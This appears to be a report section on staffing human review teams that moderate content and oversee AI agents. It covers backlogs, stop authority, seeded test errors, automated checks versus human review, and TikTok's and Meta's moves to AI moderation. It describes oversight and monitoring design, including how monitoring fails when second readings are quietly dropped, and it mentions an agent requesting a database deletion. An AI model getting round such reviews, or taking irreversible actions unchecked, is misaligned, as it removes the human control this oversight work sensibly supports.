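Suppose the employer stops hiring and reviewers leave at a steady pace. The team decides about 27 fewer cases per working day for each empty post. The table shows the backlog and how long a new case would wait if the team took the oldest cases first.

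| Length of hiring freeze | 14 leavers a year | 35 leavers a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3,000 cases, 2 working days | 8,000 cases, 4 working days |
| 6 months | 12,000 cases, 7 working days | 30,000 cases, 20 working days |
| 12 months | 49,000 cases, 30 working days | 121,000 cases, 114 working days |

Doubling the length of a hiring freeze quadruples the backlog, because more posts are empty and the earlier vacancies have lasted longer. The backlog grows slowly at first, so a manager who checks the queue after three months could easily conclude that the team is coping.

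New reviewers need six months of training, so the backlog keeps growing after the year-long hiring freeze ends. If 14 recruits start as soon as it ends, the backlog doubles to about 97,000 by the time they are trained, even if nobody else leaves and no reviewers stop working on the queue to teach them. The team can then keep up with new cases but cannot reduce the backlog. Clearing it within a year would take another 14 trained people.

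Managers can hide a staff shortage by dropping second readings. This saves 40 hours a day, the work of about 12 or 13 reviewers, so a team with 14 empty posts could keep its backlog nearly steady while losing its main check on mistakes. Anyone who monitors the backlog should also monitor how many cases get a second reading.

Unlike an asylum agency, an employer that oversees an AI system can slow down the source of its cases. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that use AI agents, recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. If the work exceeds that load, the organisation should delay the agents' actions, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. The rule is sensible, but pausing an agent costs money, so the organisation should set the limit in advance rather than leave it to a sales manager during a busy period.

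The same framework recommends inserting known errors into the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. Twenty a day would add 1% to the workload and give each of the 75 reviewers about 70 a year, enough to estimate a reviewer's detection rate to within about 10 percentage points. The test errors should not be disturbing, because quality control does not justify exposing reviewers to more abuse images.

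### Stopping the system, settling disagreements and declining cases

A fully staffed team can still fail if nobody knows who may stop the system. If all 60 reviewers on duty could stop it completely, and each did so by mistake once in 1,000 working days, there would be a mistaken shutdown about every 17 days. But requiring a senior manager's approval could leave a harmful system running all night.

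An organization can let any reviewer block a single output or pause a single agent, and let the shift leader stop the whole system. A mistaken pause of an hour is usually easy to undo. Restarting after a full stop could require agreement from someone who is not responsible for the product's revenue. Reviewers also need to know that a reasonable but mistaken pause won't count against them, or they will hesitate to use this power.

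The team also needs staff to settle disagreements. If the two readers disagree about 10% of the 400 cases they both read, and a senior reviewer needs 15 minutes to settle each disagreement, that takes ten hours a day. Under the same limit and availability, the team needs about three more people. The employer also has to decide what to do with a disputed case until it is settled. An AI agent's request to delete a database can wait, but a user's apparent threat to kill someone that evening may have to go to the police before the reviewers agree.

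Accounts of the Tumbler Ridge case differ on who overruled the staff. A written record would have settled that question. A short note of who made the decision and why would also help an overruled reviewer by showing her whether anyone had considered her reasons.

Repeated disagreements may point to a fault in the system, which reviewers of individual cases can't fix. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates oversight into real-time, systemic and compliance roles. In its example of an AI hiring tool, a manager checks the assessment of each applicant, a technician monitors the tool's overall performance, and compliance officers investigate complaints of unfairness. A review team needs to be able to report patterns, as well as individual cases, to someone in the technician's role.

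Letting reviewers decline a type of material may add less to their colleagues' workload than managers expect. Suppose 60 of a team's 75 reviewers are on duty each day, and 10% of their cases involve child abuse and take 24 hours in total to read. If everyone shares these cases, each person on duty spends 24 minutes a day on them. If a third of the team opts out, the others spend 36 minutes each, but if only 15 of the 75 reviewers are willing, the 12 on duty have to spend two hours each. The employer should therefore ask about preferences before setting the rota, and ask again later because people's willingness can change.

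### The case for replacing reviewers with AI

Using software instead would avoid most of these problems, including PTSD, resignations and the six months of training from a colleague. Social media platforms have already replaced many moderators with software. TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them automatically (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*).

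TikTok put more than 400 London jobs at risk in 2025. The following July it proposed a reorganisation in Dublin. The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026) reports that the plan would create 320 jobs but result in a net loss of about 300, which implies cutting roughly 620. A further round of lay-offs followed within weeks, according to The Irish Times' *Fresh fears for Dublin jobs as TikTok plans lay-offs* (2026).

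In March 2026 Meta announced a similar change, saying it would use more advanced AI and rely less on outside contractors, whose staff have done much of the worst-paid moderation. Large language models had replaced about half of its human moderation requests, and Meta planned to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which relays a Financial Times report. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) reports that 720 jobs are at risk at a Dublin contractor that does moderation and AI training.

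The best argument for automating moderation is that people should not have to watch abuse if a machine can recognise it. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and other leaders of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, list sparing reviewers from the most harmful content among the possible benefits. They also warn that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language.

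Meta also argues that AI makes better decisions. Its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that the company's AI systems found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Across Meta's content policies, it claims that the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more real violations. These are internal results, and Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) notes that nobody has verified them independently. Outsiders don't know which languages the tests covered or what counted as a mistake, so they can't judge whether the results were much worse than average for, say, Amharic or political satire.

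An AI system can have a lower error rate than people and still make more errors if it handles more cases. If people get 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, a system that makes 13% fewer mistakes gets about 44 wrong. But if the system is cheap enough to use on 5,000 cases, it gets about 218 wrong, and people have to hear the resulting appeals.

Meta's published error rate doesn't show what share of its removals were wrong, because it is calculated as a share of everything posted. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people posted in a quarter. For 200 billion items, that could mean up to 200 million wrongful removals. The figure also comes from 2025, before Meta announced the wider use of its new systems.

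Moderators and other employees give specific examples of errors by moderation software. A TikTok employee described software that mistook hand gestures for guns and wall stains for blood, according to TRT Haber's *TikTok yüzlerce çalışanı yapay zeka ile içerik denetimi kapsamında işten çıkarıyor*. People whose colleagues are losing their jobs have a reason to emphasise such failures, and Meta has a reason to emphasise its successes. Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs' concerns over AI moderation* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the chair of a British parliamentary committee said TikTok had failed to show that its plans would not put users at greater risk.

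Outside monitoring suggests a problem but does not measure it well. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. That is nearly five times the earlier rate, though some of the increase may have come from the group becoming better known. Infobae notes that the count does not prove that every decision was a mistake or that AI caused every suspension. Of 296 cases with a reported appeal, only 98 had a documented response.

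AI can summarise a case or draft a verdict while a person still makes the final decision. *Queue & AI* counts both the time people spend checking the AI's work and the extra work caused by errors they miss. If checking takes four minutes and missed errors add an average of half a minute, each reading takes 4.5 minutes of human time instead of six. A team with 14 of its 75 posts empty has about 4.9 minutes per reading, so its queue would stop growing once about three-quarters of its cases went through the AI. If missed errors added more than two minutes per reading, using the AI would make the backlog worse.

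### Who gets the hardest cases

Opponents of the cuts reply that automation takes the easy cases and leaves people with the hardest ones. Meta's plans partly support this. Meta says people will still make the most complex, high-impact decisions, including final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts and some reports to the police. TikTok's moderators also still have plenty of work. Up to 3% of 188 million removals in three months is as many as 5.6 million videos, or about 62,000 a day, not counting the videos that moderators watched and left up.

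However, a case that is hard to judge may not be distressing. A satirical post about a politician might puzzle a reviewer without upsetting her, while an execution video can be horrifying but break the rules so clearly that software can remove it. According to RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, Meta gives repetitive reviews of graphic content as an example of work that suits AI. If AI handles this work as promised, the cases left for human reviewers could be harder to decide but less traumatic.

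Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that moderators catch what the automated systems miss, and that they see terrorism, child sexual exploitation, rape and self-harm. This is only one former moderator's account, but it suggests that a high automation rate doesn't remove the worst material from human queues.

When AI takes over easy cases, the remaining reviewers spend more of their time on hard ones. Suppose the invented team of 75 handles 1,600 easy cases a day at 4.5 minutes each and 400 hard ones at 12 minutes each, which gives the same six-minute average. Each person on duty spends about an hour and a half of her four hours a day on hard cases. If AI takes over all the easy cases, 96 hours of work remain, including second readings, which is enough for 30 reviewers. Each person on duty then spends the full four hours on hard cases.

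If the hard cases are also the distressing ones, the employer would need to keep all 75 reviewers to hold each reviewer's exposure at its old level, and give them other work for the rest of the day. The employer could still benefit from better decisions on the easy cases, but if it cut the team by 60%, it could not claim that the software had protected the remaining reviewers. Nobody seems to have published distress scores from before and after a platform automated its moderation, so it is unclear how often this happens.

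The reply also depends on hard cases still reaching a person. A Meta employee told The Guardian that the company was shedding both low-paid contractors and full-time staff who handled complex cases, according to Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta*. Others described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their members (*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*, 2026). NDTV Profit's *TikTok Confirms Indonesia Layoffs, Plans 300 Job Cuts In Dublin* (2026) reports that TikTok's cuts would mainly affect AI data services and operations, and that some quality assurance work would move elsewhere. If these accounts are right, some difficult cases will get an automated answer.

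The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to have qualified staff supervise decisions on users' appeals and forbids them from making those decisions solely by automated means. But under a weak reading of that rule, a supervisor with thousands of appeals a day could comply without looking at most of them.

A team that oversees an AI system has another reason to keep human reviewers, because a model used as a reviewer may miss the same problems as the model it checks. A model is also unlikely to object to a bad rule, as Colleen Taylor did during Robodebt. Full human review is impossible for some systems, including the agents whose records OpenAI now searches largely by software. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests a reasonable division between automated checks for low-risk, reversible actions and human review for actions that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to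 have serious effects.

Reviewers should also check a random sample of the cases the software decides alone. In the example above, checking 10% of the 1,600 easy cases would take 12 hours a day and raise the team from 30 reviewers to 34. This would reveal errors that nobody had appealed and give recruits some simpler cases to learn on.
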